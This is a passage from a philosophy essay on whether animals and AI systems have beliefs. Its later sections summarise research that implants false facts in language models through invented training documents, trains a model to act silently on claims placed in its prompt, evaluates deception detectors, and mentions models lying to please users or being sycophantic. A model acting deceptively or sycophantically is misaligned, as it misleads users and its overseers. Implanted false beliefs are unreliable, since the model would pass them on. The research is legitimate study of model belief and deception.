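Starzak and Newen explain that a content sentence is shorthand for a set of dispositions. When we say that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, we mean that she is in a state that is about a person, his coming and the next day, and that guides what she does, as when she starts painting a picture for him. We don't imply that she can define "uncle". We understand the report relative to what three-year-olds can do, and Starzak and Newen think we understand a report about a dog relative to what dogs can do. The looseness is in the sentence, and psychologists can study the dispositions directly.

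This seems right as far as it goes. It means reports of human belief are less exact than they look, but gives us no reason to doubt that people have beliefs. Geert Keil, in a comment on another of Glock's papers, argues that human beings are the paradigm case of believers, so it cannot turn out that no human has ever held a belief. (Stich disagreed in 1979, since he allowed that the right theory of the mind might have no place for beliefs at all.) But Keil adds that no other animal is a paradigm case in this way. If he is right, people have beliefs however inexact our reports of them are, but we have no such guarantee for animals. The comparison with people therefore removes an objection to animal belief but provides no evidence for it, which has to come from what animals do.

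### More or less of a belief

Philosophers also disagree about whether an animal's beliefs would be the same sort of thing as ours. Glock calls those who see a categorical difference between human and animal minds "differentialists", and those who see only differences of degree "assimilationists". Starzak and Newen are assimilationists. On their account, an animal has a belief if:

1. it has states that carry information, are sufficiently separate from its motives, and can combine with one another and with different motives;
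2. these states have some structure, usually with parts that stand for objects, properties or substances;
3. it is sensitive to new information, can sort it, and adjusts its states in the light of new evidence.

Starzak and Newen illustrate this with rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats can learn that if there is ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, there will be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen infer that a rat's state has separate parts for the type of food, the place and the time, which the rat can rearrange when the experimenters change the rules. They think this is more than a skill, because the rat can combine what it represents about the food with different places and times. But they state the rat's belief as a full conditional in the first person, roughly "given ordinary food in arm 2 this morning, I will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday". This seems more than the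 evidence supports, because the rat could expect chocolate without thinking anything that contains "if", just as someone who sees lightning can expect thunder.

The first condition comes in degrees, because a state can combine with many others or only a few. Starzak and Newen therefore call states more or less "belief-like". They use the term differently from Stich, whose belief-like states have the functional role of belief but no specifiable content. Theirs lie on a scale whose upper end is the kind of belief people express in language. They offer the scale partly to avoid attributing beliefs too easily. They say it would be big news if frogs had beliefs, and that nobody should be able to establish this just by redefining the word.

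*What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), Ruhr-Universität Bochum's announcement of a paper by Starzak and Newen, states flatly that chimpanzees, scrub jays, crows and some dogs have beliefs. In the paper itself, Starzak and Newen answer "Yes and no" when they ask whether animals have only belief-like states and not full-blown beliefs. They think we can place an animal on a single scale by measuring how flexibly it behaves. Stich, who ended his paper with a similar-sounding remark by his son, thought the question had no answer because animals have one feature of belief without the other.

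However, flexible behaviour doesn't always involve decoupled information. Carruthers describes male crickets that can get a mate either by singing or by waiting silently near a singer to intercept the females he attracts. Singing also attracts predators and parasitic flies. A silent male may start to sing if someone removes a singing one, so his behaviour depends on his circumstances in a fairly complicated way. But Carruthers thinks the cricket is following an innate program with a decision built into it, rather than acting on beliefs. To exclude the cricket, Starzak and Newen would have to say that only *novel* behaviour counts, as they sometimes do.

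Carruthers is willing to credit honeybees with beliefs because they use the same information for different purposes. He sets out two inferences that a bee seems able to make:

| | Leaving the hive | Going home |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the food | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| Belief about where it is | At the hive | At the nectar |
| Desire | Nectar | The hive |
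| Action | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

One belief leads to opposite actions, depending on where the bee is and what it wants. A bee also uses distance to decide whether to dance for the other bees, and won't dance for even a rich source of nectar that is too far away. Carruthers rejects the alternative that bees have a separate mechanism for each activity, because at least five mechanisms would have to repeat much the same calculations.

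Starzak and Newen also think that we can describe bees in terms of belief, but place them lower on the scale than jays or rats. Carruthers instead thinks a state is either separate from an animal's motives or it isn't, and he explains differences in flexibility partly by differences in working memory. On his view, a bee might be capable of only a few thousand types of belief and a few dozen types of desire, but those would be beliefs and desires in the full sense. Starzak and Newen object that evolution more plausibly separated information from motives gradually. That is a reasonable guess about history, but it doesn't show that the states of living animals fall at many points along the scale. Vervets' knowledge about predators and their knowledge about one another, for example, could be two different kinds of state.

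### Attitudes and cognitive states

Curry thinks many of these disputes arise because people use "belief" for two things. His example is his cats, which are meowing at 7:28 in the evening because they believe it is dinner time, although he feeds them at nine. When he says this, he is ascribing what he calls an *attitude* of belief, a pattern of tendencies to act, think and feel as if something were so. He isn't making a claim about the mechanism that produces the meowing. A scientist who explains behaviour by beliefs inside the animal is talking about *cognitive states* of belief, which may or may not exist.

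Curry says that many animals have attitudes of belief, but that we should remain agnostic about whether they have cognitive states of belief. He bases this agnosticism on Lloyd Morgan's rule about higher and lower faculties. In his view, Morgan wanted scientists to consider other explanations before settling on the first one that occurred to them, and never meant to forbid them from crediting animals with minds. He compares the rule to a Quaker gun, a log that looks like a cannon and makes an advancing enemy think twice. He thinks researchers are still considering the alternatives, so it is too early for them to say whether animals have these cognitive states.

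On Curry's account, a creature has the attitude of believing something if it fits someone's everyday model of what believing it involves. People have different models for different species. In the model for humans, a creature that believes it is dinner time complains in words, while in the model for cats, it whines and rubs against people's legs. Lobsters might fit a model designed for lobsters but not one that covers many species, and coral might not fit any. If a model requires the ability to think about time, cats may only partly fit it. They would then be what Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" believers, though they might still share the cognitive state that produces the attitude in people.

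This explains why both dog owners and sceptics can sound right. Like Stich's 1983 theory, it makes the truth of a report depend partly on the person giving it. But Curry's easy yes doesn't answer the question Stich raised with his parity argument, which was whether beliefs are among the causes of what dogs do. Curry is agnostic about that. (He also wrongly lists Stich among those who deny that animals have beliefs.) Someone who thinks a dog's belief that a bone is there causes it to dig will want to know about the dog's cognitive states.

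### Belief as a natural kind

In *The Lower Bounds of Belief*, a 2026 conference abstract, Nicolas Porot is more optimistic about finding out (European Society for Philosophy and Psychology [ESPP], 2026). He requires animal beliefs to resemble human ones in format and in how they change. Porot holds that belief is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just in our way of sorting things. He thinks a vast number of species probably have beliefs, but that there is no sharp line between those that do and those that don't.

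Porot traces this fuzziness to belief's being a natural kind, one that involves several features that can occur separately. Some natural kinds do have sharp limits, since an atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. But with belief, one species might reason logically without showing other signs of a language-like format, and another might update its beliefs as people do in some ways but not in others. Porot cites tentative evidence of abstract representation in insects, from studies in which bumblebees recognised objects across sight and touch and honeybees put zero in order with other numbers. A bee might therefore meet some of the conditions for belief and fail others. This differs from Starzak and Newen's scale because an animal could be a borderline case in several different ways.

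If Porot is right, he has a reply to Stich's claim that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer. Our ordinary concept of a fish may once have left it unclear whether whales are fish, but biologists could still discover which animals whales are most closely related to. Similarly, our concept of belief might not settle whether dogs have beliefs, but psychologists might still find that the states guiding dogs' behavior are of the same kind as the states we call beliefs in people.

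Porot judges other species by how closely they resemble us, and he anticipates the charge of chauvinism. An animal might have states that function as beliefs but follow different psychological laws, and his conditions would exclude them. He replies that we have to start with the human case because we understand it best, and that what we learn about other species may later lead us to broaden the conditions. This is a sensible way to begin research, but it makes a negative result hard to interpret. An animal that failed the conditions might lack beliefs, or it might have beliefs that the conditions are too narrow to include.

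The reply also assumes that belief is a natural kind. *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* treats naturalness as a matter of degree, and accepts that there is little evidence that belief is a natural kind of neural computation. It suggests that belief might qualify in other ways, for example as a property of systems that natural selection would inevitably produce and whose behaviour we can predict from Dennett's intentional stance. Belief would then still be a natural kind, but this wouldn't obviously support Porot's requirement that beliefs have a language-like format. Andrews and Radenovic reject that requirement, and doubt that beliefs have to be representations at all.

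### Human belief as a different kind

Eric Marcus (2025), in *‘Belief’ and Belief*, accepts that animals have beliefs but argues that human belief is a different kind of state. He thinks that being rational changes the whole mind instead of adding abilities to an animal one. He imagines a rat doll with a real rat's tail glued on. The doll has a tail, but not in the sense that a rat does, however similar the two tails are inside. Likewise, he thinks a dog's belief would not be the same kind of state as ours, even if its brain activity closely resembled ours.

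Marcus's argument starts with someone who says "I believe the gun is empty, but I'm not sure." This person knows that their evidence falls short of knowledge. Marcus calls this weak belief, and holds that only a creature with the concept of knowledge can have it. We also say that a dog, Fido, believes his lost bone is in the neighbour's yard but isn't sure, since he would brave the neighbour's rottweiler if he were more confident. Marcus denies that this is weak belief. Two people might both stay back from a fenced cliff edge, one because he isn't sure the fence will hold, the other because of a fear he knows is irrational. Marcus says we can distinguish these two cases in people but not in a dog.

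Perhaps we can tell whether uncertainty or fear keeps Fido out of the neighbour's yard. Suppose the wind changes and he smells the bone there. If he now goes in despite the rottweiler, uncertainty was probably part of what kept him out. If he stays out, fear is the better explanation. The chimpanzees that weighed a rattle against a glimpse of food likewise acted on how strong their evidence was. Marcus could answer that these animals are more or less confident without being *aware* that their evidence is weak. That may well be true, but it concerns what they know about their beliefs, not whether their confidence varies.

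Marcus extends his argument to ordinary, confident belief by claiming that weak belief is a weakened form of it. Since people can put their weak beliefs into words, he argues, they must be able to put their confident ones into words too. In his view, anyone who believes something weakly is using the ability to believe it confidently, as someone doing a wheelie is using the ability to ride a bicycle. But the comparison also suggests an objection, because a child who can't do a wheelie rides a bicycle in the same sense as one who can. Similarly, the fact that people can doubt their beliefs doesn't show that the beliefs they never doubt are different in kind from a dog's.

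Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, describe the difference less drastically. They distinguish responding to reasons from reflecting on them, and argue that animals can do the first. A dog that stops digging when it finds nothing has responded to a reason, whether or not it can think about reasons.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, warns in general against adding new kinds of mental state. His examples are human, such as a hiker who trembles on a sturdy glass platform over the Grand Canyon while sincerely denying that he is afraid. Some philosophers explain this by a primitive state called an "alief", which conflicts with what the hiker believes. Thompson argues that the reasons for adding one such category would equally justify adding many more, and that we should first see what the existing ones can explain. His own categories don't fit dogs well,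 because he distinguishes beliefs partly by how readily people can report them. But anyone who wants a separate category for animals should show what it would explain that differences in language and reflection don't.

Even on Marcus's view, human and animal beliefs are both defective if they are false, and both should guide what the believer does. The parity argument for animal belief requires little more than these similarities.

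## Whether artificial systems have states that work as beliefs

Stich allowed in 1979 that a machine, like a dog, might have states that work as beliefs but whose content nobody could specify. In the same year, the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs."

McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. On his account a thermostat can have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but McCarthy expected such descriptions to be most useful for systems whose workings we know very incompletely. He thought they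 could help even when we have a program's full code, because we usually can't observe what state a running program is in, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. If a booking program keeps offering seats on a full flight, for example, a programmer can start from the idea that it falsely believes there are seats left, then look for the cause of the error.

McCarthy ascribed mental qualities to machines one at a time, and did not try to answer people who said that a machine must also do something else before it can have any. His approach conflicts sharply with Davidson's view that a creature needs endlessly many beliefs to have one. McCarthy also doubted that anyone could define belief directly for all machines. He proposed judging a way of assigning beliefs to a machine by whether it agrees with our ideas of what that machine would believe.

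This test for having beliefs is easy to pass, and Bennett's objection to Dennett's thermostat applies to McCarthy's too. The thermostat also has no concept of a room by the standard Stich applied to Fido. "It believes the room is too cold" sounds right mainly because we know what thermostats are for.

### A machine that talks

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a much harder case. When asked about bones, a good one produces accurate sentences about calcium, marrow and the middle ear, and about why a plastic bone isn't a bone. Stich's reasons for denying Fido the concept of a bone therefore don't apply to it. It also seems able to interpret what people say, which Davidson required of any believer but never held to be sufficient. A language model readily produces sentences that could give the content of a belief, which were hard to find for Fido. The dispute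 is over whether stable states inside the model guide both its statements and its actions.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) briefly explain how language models work. The model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, revises these lists through many layers of calculation, and gives every possible next word a probability. After "The cat sat on the", it should give "mat" a higher probability than "aardvark". The system picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's permanent numbers, called weights, first to improve its predictions of existing text, and then usually to make it produce answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. The temporary numbers the model computes while processing a text are called activations.

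Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022) was an early warning against using words like "believes" too freely for language models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that he hadn't meant that the models are nothing but word predictors, as some readers had thought. He thinks belief is tied to behaviour, and a bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot does something, so the word "believes" suits it slightly better, although Shanahan still wouldn't apply it to a simple chatbot without caveats. He thinks fewer caveats are needed as the systems become more sophisticated. His warning therefore applies less to today's agents, which write and run code, than to the chatbots of 2022.

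People have long treated fluent, apt speech as a sign of thought, partly because no machine could produce it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a newer sceptical argument, in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that such speech is no longer evidence of thought. They call our tendency to hear a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users had already attributed understanding to ELIZA, an early chatbot that relied on superficial verbal cues. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a modern model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent performance might just produce a stronger illusion.

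This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the impression alone. But it gives no reason to think that the models lack beliefs, and Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may be correct. To find out whether the models have beliefs, we need evidence that doesn't depend on our impression of the text.

### Looking for the states behind the words

Researchers can examine and alter a model's activations directly, which nobody can do nearly as well with a dog's brain. Goldstein and Levinstein use this work to argue that language models represent the world. They take five conditions from philosophers' theories of representation, and argue that the models' inner states meet all of them:

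- they carry information about the world;
- they help to cause what the system does;
- they interact roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning;
- their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent;
- they arose through a process of selection, as the parts of animals did.

Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

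A probe might find information that the model itself never uses. To check, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions changed to suit the altered position. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The model did equally well on those games, so it hadn't just memorised its training games.

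Some researchers think the Othello model chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Models that learn from text that A is B also sometimes fail to learn that B is A. The Othello model seems to fall between a believer and Stich's imagined dog with its dozens of separate routines, because it has one representation of the board but many separate rules for using it.

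Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the complaint that models only learn to predict words. Someone who had to predict the next word of a physics textbook would do better if they understood some physics, so training for prediction may produce representations of the world that help with the task. This seems right, but representing the world isn't enough for belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. Even in people, many states that represent the world are not beliefs. A belief that Lyon is the capital would be defective because it is false, but nothing has gone wrong if I only suppose it for the sake of argument.

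Language models are trained on text full of novels, lies and mistakes. To predict a flat-earther's next sentence, a model has to represent what the flat-earther would say rather than the earth's actual shape. A model with beliefs should therefore treat what it takes to be true differently from what it only expects a text to contain. Some researchers report that models' internal states reflect this difference. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that the studies are flawed and that the evidence so far doesn't settle whether models have beliefs.

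### Agents that keep notes

A stronger case for belief comes from systems that use a language model to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", which combine a model with files of observations, goals and plans. The best-known examples live in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent starts with a short written biography. The program then runs through a cycle:

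1. It records what the agent observes as English sentences in a "memory stream".
2. It uses the language model to pick out memories that are important and relevant.
3. It asks the model to draw general conclusions from them.
4. It asks the model for a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen.

One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

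Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs on most theories of belief.

| Theory | What belief requires | Do language agents have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Tendencies to act and reason as if something were so | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of the belief | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner state with the right content and the right effects | Yes |
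| Wide dispositionalism | The same tendencies, plus tendencies to have certain conscious experiences | At most borderline, unless they are conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | A role that the science of human cognition defines | Perhaps not |

They say that, for a representationalist, an agent's belief that the café is open is simply the sentence "the café is open" in its memory stream. The sentence can be true or false, and it affects what the agent does. They write of such agents, "Their language of thought is English!" If so, Stich's problem of finding a sentence that states the belief's content disappears, because anyone can open the memory file and read the sentence.

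I think this conclusion is a little hasty. A sentence in a file, like a note in a diary, does nothing until someone reads it and takes it to be true. Here the language model reads it, so we need to know whether the model treats the sentence as a fact about the town or as part of a script about a character planning a party, though either could produce the same party.

We could learn more with a test like the one Clayton's group gave to scrub jays that had hidden crickets. Suppose an agent has arranged the party at the café, then learns from a passing remark that the café's owner will be away all week. If it moves the party and tells the guests, it has combined two pieces of information it acquired separately. The agent that worked its neighbours' suggestions into its plans did something like this. Passing such a test would show that the agent's stored information works together as beliefs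 do, though a good enough actor would pass too.

Agents have since become far more capable. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and correct code across many files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. A natural explanation of this behavior appeals to what the agent believes about the code, but they see three complications: the agent's goals come from its user, it typically begins each session with no memory of the last, and its training may have given it only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of its instructions.

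It seems not to matter where a system's goals come from, since an employee who does what her manager asks still has beliefs about how to do it. A believer doesn't need lasting memories either. A man who can't form new memories may still believe that it is raining while he looks out of the window. In any case, designers can give a system a memory, as they did with the agents in Smallville.

The philosopher Grace Helton raises a related problem when she argues that a creature believes something only if it can change its mind in response to strong evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adapt to new information within a conversation. A coding agent that sees a test fail and returns to a file it had treated as finished has revised something, even if the change is gone the next day.

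The main difficulty in attributing beliefs to artificial systems is that some of their tendencies are shallow and vary with the prompt. If small changes in wording produce quite different behaviour, it is hard to say what the system believed all along.

### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers's term *quasi-belief* lets us describe artificial systems without settling whether they have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a creature with the corresponding belief, whether or not the system really has that belief. A coding agent plainly has quasi-beliefs about the code it is working on.

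Quasi-beliefs are nearly the reverse of Stich's belief-like states. A quasi-belief always has content, because the interpreter must supply it, but it requires nothing in particular inside the system. The puppets in Stich's objection to Dennett, which Martians control remotely, would have many quasi-beliefs. Someone who thinks that predictable behaviour is all there is to belief would count quasi-beliefs as beliefs.

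In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) takes a middle position. He suspects that many people will find Dennett's account too dependent on the interpreter. He asks instead whether we have good *explanatory* reasons to see a system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. He adds that its underlying mechanics can't rule this out, since people too consist of mindless parts. For free will, he also requires that these states make the difference to what the system does. That requirement seems right too for deciding whether a coding agent has beliefs in Stich's sense, and it goes beyond quasi-belief.

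### Why a dog may be easier than a chatbot

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, compare the problem directly with the one about animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They adopt something close to Dennett's intentional stance, which they find useful every day. For example, a programmer may notice that a coding assistant "thinks" he is using one tool when he is using another, correct this in the prompt, and get better results. If we know two of belief, desire and action, we can often work out the third.

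With language models, they argue, all three are harder to pin down than with animals.

A model's beliefs, if it has any, shift with the context. When Adams and Dickinson made a rat ill after it ate a certain food, they could be fairly confident about what they had changed. Changing a model's prompt may change what it believes, but it may instead lead the model to play a role or give it a reason to mislead, and the resulting text could be the same in all three cases.

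We also know roughly what animals want. Smith and colleagues mention the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), which are reasonable guesses in most situations. If a hungry dog digs by the fence, we can infer that it expects food there. Nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. Its training rewarded it for predicting text well, but that doesn't show that it wants to. Evolution similarly rewarded animals for leaving descendants, but a dog digging for a bone isn't thinking about descendants.

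Finally, speech and action are hard to separate in a system that only converses. If a man says the ice is safe but walks round the lake, his action gives us good reason to doubt that he believes what he said. When a chatbot asserts one thing and later the opposite, we have only two pieces of text and no obvious way to tell which of them, if either, it believes.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can act as well as talk. This would also help us identify their desires. Goldstein and Levinstein count it against coding agents that their goals come from users, but if we set the goal ourselves, we can at least provisionally assume the agent has it. Suppose we tell an agent to tidy a folder without losing anything. It reports that a file has a backup, but copies the file before deleting it. The copying is some evidence that the agent wasn't sure the backup existed.

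Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to belief in language models, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs, so the agent playing chess with you on Tuesday has no interest in the poem you asked for on Monday. The second is that the model has a stable goal behind its changing answers, such as pleasing the user, and that some of the answers are lies. I find the first more promising. If we can always explain an inconsistency as a lie, nothing the model does can count against our account of its beliefs, and Heyes and Dickinson had good reason to insist that something must be able to. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but that the evidence about whether they have beliefs and desires is inconclusive. They call for more research on how far a model's plans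 stay the same when the wording changes.

Smith and colleagues don't expect exact answers even in the best case. In their example, someone arrives at the office without a keycard and says that it is at home. One could describe this person as believing that it is on the bed, in the cupboard, in a coat pocket or on a flat surface somewhere. Many such descriptions would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which is right.

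The example doesn't go as far as Stich's. "It is at home" expresses the person's belief quite well, and they may have no belief about the cupboard. With Fido, we have trouble finding even a vague sentence that fits. But the example shows that we shouldn't expect more precision from a machine than we get from one another.

### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can also try to *create* a belief and see whether it behaves like one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

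- telling the model the claim in its prompt;
- editing the parts of the model that seem to store the relevant fact;
- training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted.

The researchers then tested how deep the belief went. Some tests checked whether the model used the claim without being asked about it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Others checked whether the model kept to the claim when challenged. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

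Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting worked well at first, but the supposed belief often disappeared under pressure. After training on documents, the model used the claims in unrelated tasks, and its answers usually continued to support them, except for some of the most absurd ones. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, a model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

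Slocum and colleagues also examined the internal states of a smaller model. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The results depended on how plausible the implanted claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, in every case |
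| An event before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in 3 cases out of 5 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally yes |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Generally yes |

The model may still believe a claim that the probes detect, because the probes might be picking up some quirk of the invented documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

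The model used the gravity claim, an inverse cube law, to solve physics problems, but it could correctly identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. The claim guided the model's problem solving but not its search for errors, so by Stich's test of inferential connection it looks more like one of Fido's imagined separate routines than like a belief. The cake claim does much better on the same test.

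The pressure tests are harder to interpret. They are a good way to expose pretence, since a model that is only playing along will probably stop when told to. But a believer should also give way to good evidence. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island seemed to have beliefs partly because they changed their choices when a clue turned out to be worthless. A model that still says to bake cakes at 450°F after every argument against it may have a belief, but it isn't showing the sensitivity to evidence that the chimpanzees did. Slocum and colleagues found a similar insensitivity in how the beliefs formed. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, although a human reader would normally care.

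A follow-up study shows this dependence on context especially clearly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model believe whatever they put in a marked place in its prompt. They trained it on documents about false claims, with the relevant claim in that place each time, and then tested it on new claims. They measured how often it acted on a new claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on the claims too, but its answers nearly always mentioned that they came from the prompt.

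These beliefs were less robust than those produced by training on a single claim, and the model gave them up more readily when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. They also last only as long as the prompt. With the same weights, the model can act as if a claim is true in one conversation and false in the next, which fits the suggestion that each conversation has its own believer.

When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes something, they mean that it behaves as if it does, which Chalmers would call a quasi-belief. They tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the rate on some tests but made it harder to trust, because they were training the model to produce the behaviour they used as evidence.

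For this reason they also translated the model's activations into vocabulary and counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, such words were common when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare as they were for true claims, even though nobody had trained it on this measure. This suggests, more strongly than the answers alone, that the model wasn't silently rejecting the false claim. But a model could also fail to reject a claim because it never considered whether the claim was true.

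## Saying what an artificial system represents

If words like "false" turn up often in a model's activations, the idea of falsehood probably plays some part in its processing. But we can't tell from this which claim, if any, the model takes to be false. So even if a system has states that work as beliefs, we still need content sentences for them, which Stich could not find for Fido's.

The difficulty varies between machines. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and has no words. Language models learned from human writing, and Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that they arguably inherit the meanings of our words. If he is right, a model that writes about wallabies gets some of the help from other speakers that Stich got with the same word. Neither Fido nor AlphaZero has this help. Even so, knowing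 what a language model's sentences mean doesn't tell us whether it believes them.

### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a research programme, propositional interpretability, which aims to explain what an AI system does by working out its propositional attitudes, largely from its internal mechanisms. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of what the system believes and wants. In his chess example, the log records that a program has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and therefore adopts the goal of moving it there.

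No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining is also disposed to accept that it is raining or pigs can fly, and endlessly many other claims like it. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. He also allows the log to list "goals" and "models" in a sense broad enough that even a thermostat has them, so researchers can start without settling whether a system has a mind.

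Chalmers takes the format for entries from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, desires and means. Each entry would record one of Karl's beliefs or desires, with its strength, its time, and a sentence in our language or Karl's that gives its content. Fido doesn't fit this format, because he has no language and, if Stich is right, no sentence of ours can give the content. Chalmers accepts that some contents may not be expressible in either language, and says that we may need new notation to capture them, perhaps imperfectly. He also wants to include the map-like representations of mice and bees. Stich took the problem as a reason to doubt that the word "belief" applies, while Chalmers treats it as a shortage of notation. Chalmers's approach seems sensible, though the notation still has to be devised.

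Lewis didn't think anyone could interpret Karl this way in practice, since nobody knows enough about a living brain. Chalmers points out that we can have nearly complete knowledge of an AI system's computations and find out what it would do in other conditions. This is the clearest advantage of studying machines rather than animals. It doesn't solve Stich's problem by itself, because his imaginary psychologists also knew exactly what set off Fido's bone response and still had no content sentence.

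According to Chalmers, theories of mental content mostly appeal to *information*, meaning what a state correlates with, and *use*, meaning what the state leads the system to do. The psychologists' list of triggers for Fido's response, however, covers only information. Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often doesn't settle which of several possible contents a state has. Philosophers increasingly combine the two.

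Content may also depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different substance. A person there could match someone on Earth in every relevant internal respect and still have beliefs about that substance instead of water. If the same is true of machines, a full record of a system's computations won't determine what its beliefs are about. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the system's surroundings, or settling for vaguer entries such as "the clear liquid around here".

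### Why finding a concept is not finding a belief

Researchers have had more success finding concepts inside networks than finding beliefs. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the system had it as a goal, believed it, or was only supposing it. Similarly, if we found brain cells that were active whenever Fido dealt with bones, we couldn't tell from them whether he believed there was a bone by the fence, wanted one, or had just noticed that his bone was gone.

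Chalmers reviews four methods that might contribute to a thought log.

| Method | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finding which activations make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Handles one fact at a time, chosen in advance |
| Probes | Working out from activations whether a key is in a chest | Researchers must choose the propositions and know which are true |
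| Sparse autoencoders | Finding a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge | Finds concepts more easily than propositions or attitudes |
| Chain of thought | Reading the reasoning that a model writes out | The text may leave out or misstate the real reasons |

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's processing of the words "The Eiffel Tower", then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the answer "Paris". They can then alter that part so that the model answers "Rome". The altered model also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if its belief had changed. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers may have changed what the model associates with a phrase more than what it believes about a tower.

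A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million units, about a hundred of them active at a time, to study their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the model, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. This was evidence that the unit carried information about the bridge and that the model used that information. Nobody could easily test Fido's concept of a bone by amplifying it. But other bridges could also activate the unit, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may be only roughly right. Another unit was active when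 the model was being sycophantic, but a model, like a person, can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.

Jiahai Feng and colleagues have made some progress toward identifying propositions, not just concepts. They trained some probes to pick out names and countries, and another to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for a narrow range of statements, and it gives no general way to tell beliefs from goals.

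### Chess ideas that people lack

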